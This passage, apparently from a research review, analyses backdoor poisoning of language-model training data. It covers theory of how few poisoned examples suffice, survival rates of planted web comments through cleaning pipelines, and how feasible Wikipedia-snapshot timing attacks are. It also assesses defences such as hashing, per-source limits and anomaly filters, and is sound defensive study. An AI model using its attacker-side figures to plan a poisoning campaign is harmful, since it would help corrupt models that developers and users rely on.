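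Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes, with poisoned fractions from 1% to 36%. The fitted slopes were close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. For the image sets, they drew the training points from Gaussian clouds fitted to the images. These points already satisfy the main assumption of the theory, so the test is weaker than it sounds. In a separate, more informative comparison, an ordinary neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were frozen. None of the tests involved a language model or a poisoned fraction near one in a million.

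The paper presents its result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count. The result is consistent with a near-constant count, in that success depends less steeply on the fraction of poisoned data than a linear model would suggest, but it does not derive one. If the trigger's strength stays the same, $\pi\alpha^4$ is constant only when the fraction $\pi$ is constant, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the data. The model could hardly produce a count, because it assumes unlimited training data, and the amount of poison can therefore appear in the result only as a fraction.

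In the pretraining experiment, the poisoned share fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models. Read literally, the feature-learning law implies that the largest model would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout, and the attack did not weaken. Larger models may represent the trigger more distinctly, which would amount to a stronger trigger, but this is a guess. In the runs that changed only the amount of text, the share varied fourfold, so the law would require a trigger 1.4 times as strong. An effect that small would be easy to miss with three random seeds per setting.

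The more basic difference from text is that clean points in the Gaussian clouds vary in every direction, including the trigger's. Some therefore look partly triggered but carry the correct label, which counteracts the backdoor. In the paper's formulas, the required strength is proportional to the spread of the clean data along the trigger direction, so at zero spread it is zero for any poisoned fraction. (The accompanying text mistakenly says that high-spread directions need less strength.) A nonsense phrase that no clean document contains is much closer to the zero-spread case than to the Gaussian one.

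### Proofs that one example can be enough

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove when a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs for one example assumed that the attacker knew the entire training set or its exact distribution. Here the attacker sees no individual training example, but knows how many there are, a bound $R$ on their length as vectors, the learning algorithm and its settings, the model's architecture and the range of its outputs.

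For a linear classifier, the proof turns on a contest between one poisoned example of length $r$ and $n$ clean ones. Let $\tau$ be a bound on the cosine similarity between the poisoned example and any clean example, so that $\tau = 0$ means they share no direction at all. Let $C$ be the weight that training gives to fitting examples rather than keeping the coefficients small. The backdoor is guaranteed if

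$$r^2 > n\tau R\,r + \frac{1}{C}$$

The left side is the push that the poisoned example gives to its own score. The term $n\tau R\,r$ is the most that all the clean examples together could push the other way. When $n$ is large, the condition becomes roughly $r > n\tau R$, so ten times as much clean data requires a poisoned example ten times as long. Clean data therefore still dilutes the backdoor in this case, and the attacker can succeed with one example only by making it stronger.

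If the clean data has no component in the poisoned example's direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition shrinks to $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. This doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so adding more such data would not weaken the backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as a model that never saw the poison, so a test on clean inputs would not reveal the backdoor. This is the clearest mathematical version of the argument about "velvet anchovy", although it covers only linear models.

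The theorem for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network must be built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, with no constant offsets. Its layers must be very wide, and training must leave its weights close to their random starting values. The attacker must also know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues say their results are most relevant to networks of this kind, whose internal features barely change during training. Seddik and Seddik attribute the vulnerability of modern networks to the opposite behavior, feature learning.

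The proof also relies on the fact that doubling an input to these networks doubles the output, so the attacker can enlarge the trigger at test time until it overwhelms the rest of the input. An attacker cannot do this with text, because a phrase's vector cannot be a thousand times longer than those of other phrases and language models rescale their internal signals at each layer. Training programs also commonly cap the size of each adjustment to the model. The theorems therefore do not imply that one web page could backdoor a chatbot.

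In experiments on seven data sets of roughly 1,000 to 50,000 examples, including spam detection and image recognition, one poisoned example planted a working backdoor with little loss on clean data. The poisoned example usually needed far less strength than the proofs require. On three of the sets, it was no longer than the longest clean example, so a filter based only on length would have missed it. The team did not test whether any other filter would have caught it.

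Peinemann and colleagues also review earlier bounds, one of which is a true count. Manoj and Blum considered linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions whose clean data fills only some of those dimensions, leaving unused directions again. The number of poisoned examples in their result scales as

$$\frac{d + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the backdoor's error rate and $\delta$ the chance that the attack fails. With 1,000 dimensions, $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this comes to about 10,000 examples, up to a constant factor. The size of the clean data set does not matter, but the count rises with the number of dimensions. Applied naively to language models, it would predict that bigger models need more poison, and experiments point the other way. Two other bounds in the review divide by the poisoning rate and become almost meaningless when the rate is one in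 a million.

### General damage follows the share

General damage to a model behaves differently from a backdoor, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* tries to explain how it grows with the share of poison. The measure of damage is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate in tokens. The team pretrained five sizes of model, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison consisted of short conversations in which a fixed trigger preceded either gibberish or French. An attacker might use much the same material to plant a backdoor, but the reported results come from text without the trigger, and the rates were higher than in most work on backdoors.

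The damage roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share of the data, $\Delta \approx C\epsilon^a$, with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number. This is odd because a simple argument predicts $a = 2$. A fully trained model sits at a smooth minimum of its loss. A small share of poison moves it a distance proportional to $\epsilon$, and since the loss is flat at the minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. The team proves that any sufficiently smooth model of this type gives whole-number exponents, so the observed exponent must come from something less smooth.

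Their explanation is that much of the useful information in training data comes from rare, extreme examples. They built a regression model with $P$ coefficients and $D$ examples, each of which carries information about one coefficient. Example sizes are heavy-tailed, with a probability of $t^{-q}$ that a size exceeds $t$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. Training clips everything above a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold keeps more of the rare clean information but also gives the poison more influence, so the best threshold depends on the poisoning rate.

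The resulting exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each coefficient.

- **Scarce data.** When $P/D$ stays fixed as the rate falls, each coefficient has only a handful of clean examples. Most coefficients receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can move the one it hits by an amount of order $\tau$. The lowest achievable damage scales as $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.
- **Ample data.** When $D$ is first made enormous relative to $P$, every coefficient receives many clean and many poisoned examples. Clean data dilutes the poison everywhere, and the damage scales as $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$.

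For $q = 2$, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poisoning rate 100-fold reduces the damage 10-fold when data is scarce and 100-fold when it is ample. Simulations of the regression model matched both predictions.

The connection to language models is looser. Using a simplified picture of late training, the team argues that stopping training after a finite time acts like the clipping threshold, because the model has not yet learned along directions where its loss is nearly flat. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters fit the assumption that there are many such directions. But several other assumptions remain untested, and the exponent in the real runs varied with model size and training time. The team also warns that the law may not hold at arbitrarily small rates, the range where a few hundred poisoned pages would fall.

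The regression model contains no trigger, but it helps explain why one set of poisoned data can follow both kinds of law. In the scarce-data case, $N$ poisoned examples damage about $N$ coefficients, and the error at each of these does not shrink when the number of coefficients and the size of the corpus grow in proportion. The average error over all $P$ coefficients does shrink, because it is proportional to $N/P$. Perplexity on clean text is an average of this sort, while a test with the trigger measures only the error where the poison had its effect.

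The two measurements can therefore differ greatly for the same model. If 1% poison raised clean perplexity by 5%, and the exponent stayed at 1 at lower rates, the rise would be 0.0008% at the 0.00016% poison rate of the largest gibberish experiment. That is far too small to notice in a training run, yet at that rate the trigger still raised perplexity by more than 200. Capping the share of text from untrusted sources protects against general degradation, but it helps against a backdoor with a rare trigger only if it keeps the number of poisoned documents below the few hundred that the attack needs.

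## Control of data sources and ordinary data cleaning

Most web pages never reach a language model, because developers discard them first. Suppose an attacker places text on $M$ pages. Each page has a probability $s$ of surviving collection and cleaning, and training shows each survivor to the model $r$ times on average. The expected number of poisoned examples that the model sees is then

$$E = M \times s \times r$$

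The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a defence that halves $s$ doubles the number of pages the attacker needs, whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or twenty trillion. Measures that lower $s$ or $r$ therefore still help when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned pages. Limiting the poisoned share of the data does not help, because a few hundred pages are already far below any share that a developer would notice.

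### What cleaning pipelines remove

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, shows how much text a developer throws away. The team began with 245 billion raw web pages from outside data providers and Common Crawl. They extracted the main text from each page and deleted exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. They then used a language identifier to separate out the non-English text, which they processed separately. The remaining text came to 111 trillion tokens. Deleting near-copies reduced this to 53 trillion, applying rules about features such as document length and word length reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and filtering with trained classifiers left 9.7 trillion, about 9% of the 111 trillion.

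The way the team chose its rules makes their purpose clear. A language model scored a random sample of several thousand documents in each subject area from 0 to 4 for quality. For each candidate rule, the team then divided the rise in average quality by the share of text that the rule removed. Because the overall average is a weighted mean of the kept and the removed text, this measure of efficiency simplifies:

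$$e = \frac{\bar q_{\text{kept}} - \bar q_{\text{all}}}{\text{share removed}} = \bar q_{\text{kept}} - \bar q_{\text{removed}}$$

A rule is efficient if the text it removes scores much worse than the text it keeps. A perfect rule that removed 250 well-written poisoned pages and nothing else would have an efficiency near zero, no better than deleting text at random, so the team would have had no reason to adopt it. The sample probably would not have contained such pages anyway, because if one document in a million is poisoned, a sample of 5,000 has a 0.5% chance of including any.

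Quality classifiers serve the same purpose. For Beam, a language model labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, and a smaller classifier was trained to reproduce those labels using little enough computing to run on the whole pool. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes the open DCLM pipeline, which Olmo 3 largely follows, as leaving model-based filtering until last because it needs the most computing.

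Some developers also remove text that their policies prohibit. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* includes a classifier for this, which might catch poisoned examples that contain openly harmful answers but would be unlikely to flag ones that look harmless, such as a pancake recipe.

Filtering choices that improve training can also let more poison through. The Beam team found that widely used filtering rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in its technical web text, so it wrote less strict rules for those subjects. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some mediocre text for variety. Both choices are sensible, but they raise $s$ for planted text along with everything else.

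### How often a planted comment survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated $s$ for one route into the data, the comment sections under web pages. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

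A page is injectable if it has a comment section. The extraction program captures a comment if the comment remains in the extracted plain text. Filtering then keeps or discards the page. Each probability is conditional on the comment passing the previous stage.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for comment sections. It replaced existing comments in the saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. It then ran the edited pages through the extraction program and filters used for Olmo 3.

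| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment remains in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, so the product is

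$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. This is the chance that an attempt on one randomly chosen page ends up in the training data, which is different from a poisoning rate. An attacker who wants $n$ surviving documents has to try $n/p$ pages, and for 250 documents that comes to about 190,000.

The figure of 190,000 overstates the difficulty of the attack in one respect, because it includes pages without a comment section, which an attacker can identify and avoid. On pages with a comment section, the chance that a comment survives is $0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 4\%$, so an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive.

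In other respects, HALFLIFE makes the attack look easier than it is. It leaves out moderation and spam protection because saved pages don't show them. In a larger count of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. The calculation also starts from pages that the crawler has already fetched, so it doesn't account for the chance that the crawler returns after a comment appears.

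An attacker may need more than 250 surviving comments, because the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment were much longer than a comment of 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. To match that experiment's 420,000 poisoned tokens, about 8,400 comments would have to survive, and the attacker would have to post more than 200,000. It is unclear whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more, so the number of posts required, even before moderation, could lie anywhere between the number needed for 250 to survive and this higher figure. Graf and colleagues found that training on such comments shifted small models' preferences between brands, but they set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, not as a fixed number of comments.

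The filters remove most poisoned pages, but not because they detect the poison. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference the team considers insignificant. Much of the loss is unrelated to comments. For example, an English-only pipeline drops all pages in other languages.

The filters score whole documents, so a planted comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of its page. Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds to help them pass did not significantly increase survival. In one example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Stricter quality filters would make the attack harder, but mainly by discarding more of the web.

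The measurements cover a single open pipeline, and companies may crawl and filter quite differently. If poisoned text were ten times less likely to survive crawling and filtering, an attacker would need to poison 1.9 million randomly chosen pages, or post about 63,000 comments on pages that accept them, to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. That would be hard for a casual prankster but easier for a well-funded group.

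### Duplicates, advertisements and rewritten text

Removing duplicates did not affect the planted comments in HALFLIFE because the filter compared whole documents and each comment sat under a different article. Ettinger and colleagues also trimmed repeated passages within the Olmo 3 documents, but only passages of at least 500 bytes, about twice the length of the average planted comment. Deduplication does little against 250 documents that differ from one another, though it works well against an attacker who publishes the same page 260,000 times.

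Pipelines also differ in which copies they keep. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recently crawled document in each group of near-copies, so a tampered page can replace its earlier, clean version. The Laguna team removed near-copies only within each crawl, because it found that pages recurring across crawls are more likely to contain useful facts. A planted passage on a long-lived page could then enter the data several times. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping several near-copies from each group, partly because widely copied documents tend to be better. These choices are reasonable for training a capable model, but a developer worried about poison might choose differently.

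Advertisements are a poor way to get poisoned text into training data. Like comments, they put a stranger's words on someone else's page, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when it runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run that code. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that the surrounding page cannot read. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic links or stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser.

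This protection is a side effect of how browsers isolate advertisements, and it works however many advertisements are poisoned. It does not cover sponsored articles, which the study left out because the site's owner approves them.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test the effect on poison, Graf and colleagues planted each of four kinds of poison in 257 to 310 documents and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition of an earlier instruction survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. The content of harmful answers that followed a trigger survived in 70.0%, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

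Rewriting is therefore much better at removing strange text than at removing false or harmful text. It acts on each document separately, so its effect does not depend on the poisoning rate. If a rare-string trigger survives rewriting 6.7% of the time, the attacker needs about 15 times as many poisoned documents, at any corpus size. For a planted claim, the attacker needs only 50% more. Backdoors triggered by an ordinary phrase probably fall between the two, though the experiment did not test one. The benefit disappears if the developer trains on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones.

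### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Developers can also control where data comes from and check that nobody has altered it. Much of the advice on this goes back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which examined ten image data sets distributed as lists of web addresses. Each user downloaded the pictures afresh, so anyone who bought an expired domain on a list could change what later users received. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large sets. In a simulated attack on a set of 400 million images, altering only 1,000 of them, or 0.00025%, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

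Dataset maintainers can protect users from altered files with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for each item, and users discard any download that doesn't match. The check runs on each file separately, so the poisoning rate doesn't affect it. It catches even one altered picture among a billion.

Checking hashes can discard a lot of harmless data, though. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a set of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. The maintainers of six of the ten data sets nevertheless adopted hashes after the team contacted them,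 and the team added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself on a regular schedule, and language model developers train on those copies. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got edits into the copied versions of 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% for other languages. They suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding each copy back long enough to apply trusted editors' corrections.

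They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo from 50% to 90%. An attacker would then need to make about 2,500 edits instead of 500 for 250 to survive, however large the rest of the corpus is. The estimate is an average, and more edits might survive on articles that get little attention or if the edits look harmless to a human editor.

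The team told Wikipedia about the problem. Two years later, the US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) still described the timing of the copies as predictable and recommended the same two remedies. The agency wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some developers get part of the protection by using old copies. Olmo 3 used Wikipedia text from March 2023, which excludes all later edits but keeps any malicious ones already in that copy.

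Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that neither remedy transfers well to a general web crawl. Common Crawl stores the pages itself, so all its users receive the same text, and someone who buys an expired domain cannot change the stored copy. But there is no trusted original to compare the pages with and no editor to correct them. If the prankster's blog contained "velvet anchovy" from its first day, a hash check would not detect the phrase, because the page would not have changed.

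Language model pipelines mostly use hashes to find exact copies, as the Beam team did. The xGen-small team also stored each document's web address and crawl time next to its hash. If a page turns out to be hostile, the developer can use these records to find everything else from the same site and remove it before the next training run, though the records don't reveal poison themselves. Richer records are less common. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones, including FineWeb and DCLM, and lists none of the four as extracting details such as a page's publication date.

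### Comments, older copies and limits per source

For crawled pages, Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs handle readers' comments separately from the main text, either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. They did not test the idea. Based on their figures, if the extraction program removed 95% of the comments that now get through, an attacker would need to post about 126,000 comments, instead of 6,300, for 250 to survive. Like hashing, this defense works at any poisoning rate.

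Removing user-submitted text would discard some good text, and on a forum it would discard the whole page. It also wouldn't stop the pancake blogger, who owns the site and can put anything in the main text. A milder option is to give less weight to pages that accept comments from anyone. Halving a page's weight halves the model's expected exposure to any poison on it.

The same team also suggests comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating new user-written text as riskier. This could expose a sudden burst of similar comments, but a busy blog constantly gets new comments, and almost all of them are harmless. Also, about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 Common Crawl were new, so they had no earlier copy for comparison.

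When removing near-duplicate pages, developers could keep the oldest copy instead of the newest, so that later tampering would often have no effect. However, they would also lose corrections and updates, and this would not stop an attacker who published poisoned text early enough.

Limits on how much any one source may contribute are also worth considering, but only if they are set as a number of documents rather than a percentage. A rule that no website may supply more than 0.1% of a corpus of 260 million documents allows each site 260,000 pages. A limit of 10 pages per site would force an attacker with 250 poisoned pages to spread them over 25 sites, which is inconvenient but feasible. This limit would also damage the corpus, because the August 2026 crawl averaged 53 pages per host and many useful sites have thousands. It would not stop planted comments, which can sit on thousands of unrelated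 sites.

Carlini and colleagues discuss a stricter limit, which is to trust a piece of information, such as the pairing of an image with its caption, only if it appears on many independent websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites for each pairing, and because the required number of sites would be fixed, the protection wouldn't weaken as the dataset grows. This rule is difficult to apply to ordinary text because most useful articles appear in only one place, while an attacker can easily repeat a claim across many sites by posting comments.

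### Repetition multiplies whatever gets through

Developers repeat the sources they value most and use only part of the others, which changes $r$, the number of times the model trains on each surviving page.

The table shows the average number of passes over the data when training two recent models, and how many different poisoned documents would produce 250 exposures. For Olmo 3, each average is the number of tokens used in training divided by the number in the source pool.

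| Source | Average passes | Poisoned documents for 250 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, best-scoring 5% of web text in the team's example | 7 | 36 |
| Olmo 3, mathematical web pages | 4.5 | 56 |
| Olmo 3, program code | 3.0 | 84 |
| Beam, program code | 2.32 | 108 |
| Beam, science and technical text | 2.11 | 118 |
| Beam, English web text | 1.51 | 166 |
| Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.68 | 368 |
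| Olmo 3, all Common Crawl text | 0.55 | 451 |

The number of times the model trains on a page varies a good deal around the averages, because the Olmo 3 team left out much of its cleaned Common Crawl text and repeated the pages its classifier rated best. The classifier meant to keep out bad text therefore also determines how often the model trains on a poisoned page.

The last column is only a rough guide, because the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment were all different. Seven passes over 36 documents may teach a model less, or something narrower, than one pass over 250. Repetition probably still counts, because it adds separate training steps that contain poison, and Souly and colleagues suspect an attack needs such steps.

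This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so limiting repetition protects a large model as much as a small one. The Beam team capped repetition at about two passes for English web text, though it did so for efficiency. A developer who wants more repetition than that could reserve the extra passes for sources that outsiders cannot easily write to. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected academic papers with a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories. Code is harder to protect because anyone can publish a repository. When identical files appeared in several repositories, the Beam team kept the copy from the one with more stars and forks, but a repository's popularity is weak evidence that nobody has planted anything in it.

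### Official guidance, suppliers and contractors

Guidance from NSA and its partners, which covers the whole supply chain, recommends keeping a signed record of where each piece of data came from and every later change to it. The record should allow additions but no silent edits. The guidance also advises developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. These controls stop tampering after collection, for example by an employee or an intruder. They work even if only one document is altered, so they are well suited to attacks that use a small fixed number of poisoned examples. However, a poisoned web page collected in the normal crawl would still receive a valid signature.

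The guidance acknowledges that it can offer little help with crawled data. It repeats the suggestion of requiring agreement between many websites, calls filtering malicious text a "best-effort endeavor", and advises organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it for now. Large language model developers have not followed that last piece of advice and continue to use Common Crawl.

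The guidance's recommendation to add more clean data looks wrong in light of later experiments. According to the guidance, when the poisoned examples are few, clean data can "outnumber" them until the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made almost no difference in that case.

Later official documents deal with other problems. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports on advice about AI agents that includes managing third-party components, and refers to a separate document for data security. In October 2026, NSA, CISA and the US standards agency NIST published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices do not count the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as an AI control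 incident, because the model is carrying out an attacker's instructions. Executive Gov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, which describes the 250-document result, still cites the 2025 document on data security.

Suppliers need separate attention because they can reach the smaller data sets used in post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, discusses how poisoned data sets and ready-trained models can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, urges organisations to vet their data sources and to keep tracking and validating the data afterwards. The Beam report mentions third-party providers of web pages, but its account of web curation covers quality and duplication, not how the team vetted those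 providers.

NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a formal certificate from each supplier that the data contains no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign it without having noticed 50 bad examples among 100,000. The certificate makes suppliers more accountable and may prompt better checks, but the protection comes from those checks.

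Limits per person are more promising here than limits per website, because a developer can find out who wrote each example. If a company buys 10,000 fine-tuning examples from five contractors who write equal shares, each supplies 2,000, far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo in one experiment. If 500 contractors write 20 each, one dishonest contractor would supply too few to reach that range, but only slightly fewer than the 24 that nearly always worked in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

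The limit has to stay at 20 examples per contractor when the company buys more data. If the limit were instead 0.2% of the total, each contractor could contribute 20 examples to a set of 10,000 and 2,000 to a set of a million. Hiring more people also means vetting more people, and the limit fails if one person can work under several names. A developer cannot apply it to conversations from anonymous users, such as the public's chatbot conversations in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, unless the developer can tell how many came from the same person.

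## Anomaly detection when poisoned examples are very rare

Checks on suppliers and limits on contributors let some poison through, so a developer may also want to search the collected data for it. An anomaly detector scores every training example by how unusual it is and flags those with the highest scores. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on data sets where the attacker poisoned 1% to 10% of the examples. In the largest gibberish experiment, only about one document in a million was poisoned, or 250 documents in total.

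### False alarms at one in a million

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and that a filter has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter flags about 248 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones, or roughly 10,500 clean documents for each poisoned one. A full-time reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would find a poisoned one about once a month and need more than 20 years to finish. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

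If the developer simply deletes everything the filter flags, the same error rate is tolerable, because it removes only 1% of the data and ordinary cleaning already discards far more (the Beam team kept about 9% of its English web text). But a filter for unusual text will probably delete dialects, poetry and obscure technical subjects at the highest rates, so the damage could be worse than losing a random 1%.

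Deletion also leaves the developer not knowing whether anybody attacked. Reading 10,000 random documents barely helps, because the chance that they include a poisoned one is only about 1%:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0096$$

If the 10,000 documents come from the flagged pile instead, the chance rises to about 61%. So a filter can narrow the search even when nearly all its alarms are false, as long as the reviewer would recognise a poisoned document on reading it.

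Post-training data sets are much smaller, so false alarms are manageable. Suppose a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contains 90 poisoned ones, the upper end of what the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo needed. The same filter would flag 89 of them along with about 1,000 clean examples, and one person could read all the flagged examples in a few days.

### How much recall a filter needs

A filter does not have to catch every poisoned example to stop an attack. Let $N$ be the poison count before filtering and $R$ the filter's recall, so that $(1-R)N$ poisoned examples survive. If the attack fails whenever $n^*$ or fewer survive, the filter is good enough when

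$$(1-R)N \le n^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \ge 1 - \frac{n^*}{N}$$

The size of the corpus does not appear. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, and setting $n^* = 100$ gives these figures:

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed | Survivors at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

A filter with recall $R$ multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must plant by $1/(1-R)$, so at 90% recall the attacker must plant ten times as many. A mediocre filter is therefore enough against an attacker who plants barely enough poison, but only a nearly perfect one stops an attacker who can plant 10,000 documents.

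In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for perfect recall, that even a few remaining poisoned examples may preserve a backdoor, but their own results include a counterexample. On WebQA, a set of trivia questions, a rival filter, GraCeFul, missed 10% to 12% of the poisoned examples, yet the backdoor never activated in tests of models trained on the filtered data. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 340 poisoned examples, of which 35 to 39 would have remained.

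An older image experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. In one run, their filter missed 57 of the 250, a recall of 77%. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

But a recall of 91% was not enough to stop an attack called ToxicTextCLIP in an experiment in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tests a filter for pairs of images and captions. Deleting only the poisoned pairs that the filter caught lowered the attack success rate from 81% to 79%, while deleting all of them lowered it to 1.6%. The percentages are consistent with 900 poisoned pairs, so about 78 remaining pairs were apparently enough for this attack to work.

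Filters therefore need near-perfect recall against some attacks but not others, and a developer rarely knows $n^*$ in advance. In the LoRA experiments, 15 examples already gave 31% success, and an $n^*$ of 15 would raise the recall needed against 250 examples to 94%. The hidden tool call attack of Pallakonda and colleagues never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, so a filter would need a recall of only slightly over 25% to stop an attack that used 1,000.

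The formula requires the recall on the attack that actually happens, but published figures are often averages over several attacks. Poisoned examples from one attacker usually share a trigger and a target behaviour, so a filter tends to catch most of them or hardly any. An average recall of 60% could mean that the filter catches every poisoned example in six attacks out of ten and none in the other four.

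### Spectral signatures

To look for spectral signatures, the developer trains a network on the suspect data. One of the network's later layers produces a vector of numbers for every example with a given label. A poisoned picture has to push the network towards the wrong label, so its vector tends to have a strong component that clean pictures lack. The method subtracts the average vector from each one, finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, and scores each example by the square of its position along that direction. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest.

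The poisoning rate enters this procedure in two places. The number of deletions is 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the poisoned share, so the developer has to guess that limit. The rate also determines whether the direction of greatest variation has anything to do with the poison. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, and suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The gap between the averages then adds

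$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2$$

to the variance along the line between them. If this is small next to $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest variation will probably reflect some natural variety in the clean data. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

| Poisoned share | Squared distance required | Distance required |
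|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60\,\sigma^2$ | $7.7\,\sigma$ |
| 5% | $120\,\sigma^2$ | $11\,\sigma$ |
| 1% | $600\,\sigma^2$ | $24\,\sigma$ |
| 1 in a million | $6{,}000{,}000\,\sigma^2$ | $2{,}449\,\sigma$ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the team did not try to find the smallest constant that would work. But a better constant would not help much when only one example in a million is poisoned. Even a poisoned group $100\,\sigma$ from the clean average, which would be obvious to anyone who knew which direction to check, would add only $0.01\,\sigma^2$ to the variance, making that direction hard to find.

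A version of the proof for finite data sets also requires the number of examples $n$ to be at least of the order of $d \ln n / \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The poison count, $\varepsilon n$, must therefore be at least of the order of $d \ln n$. This minimum hardly grows with the corpus, but it is large for a language model. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common length in models of 7 billion parameters, and 260 million documents, it is about 79,000 poisoned documents, up to an unknown constant. The proof therefore offers no assurance against an attack that uses 250.

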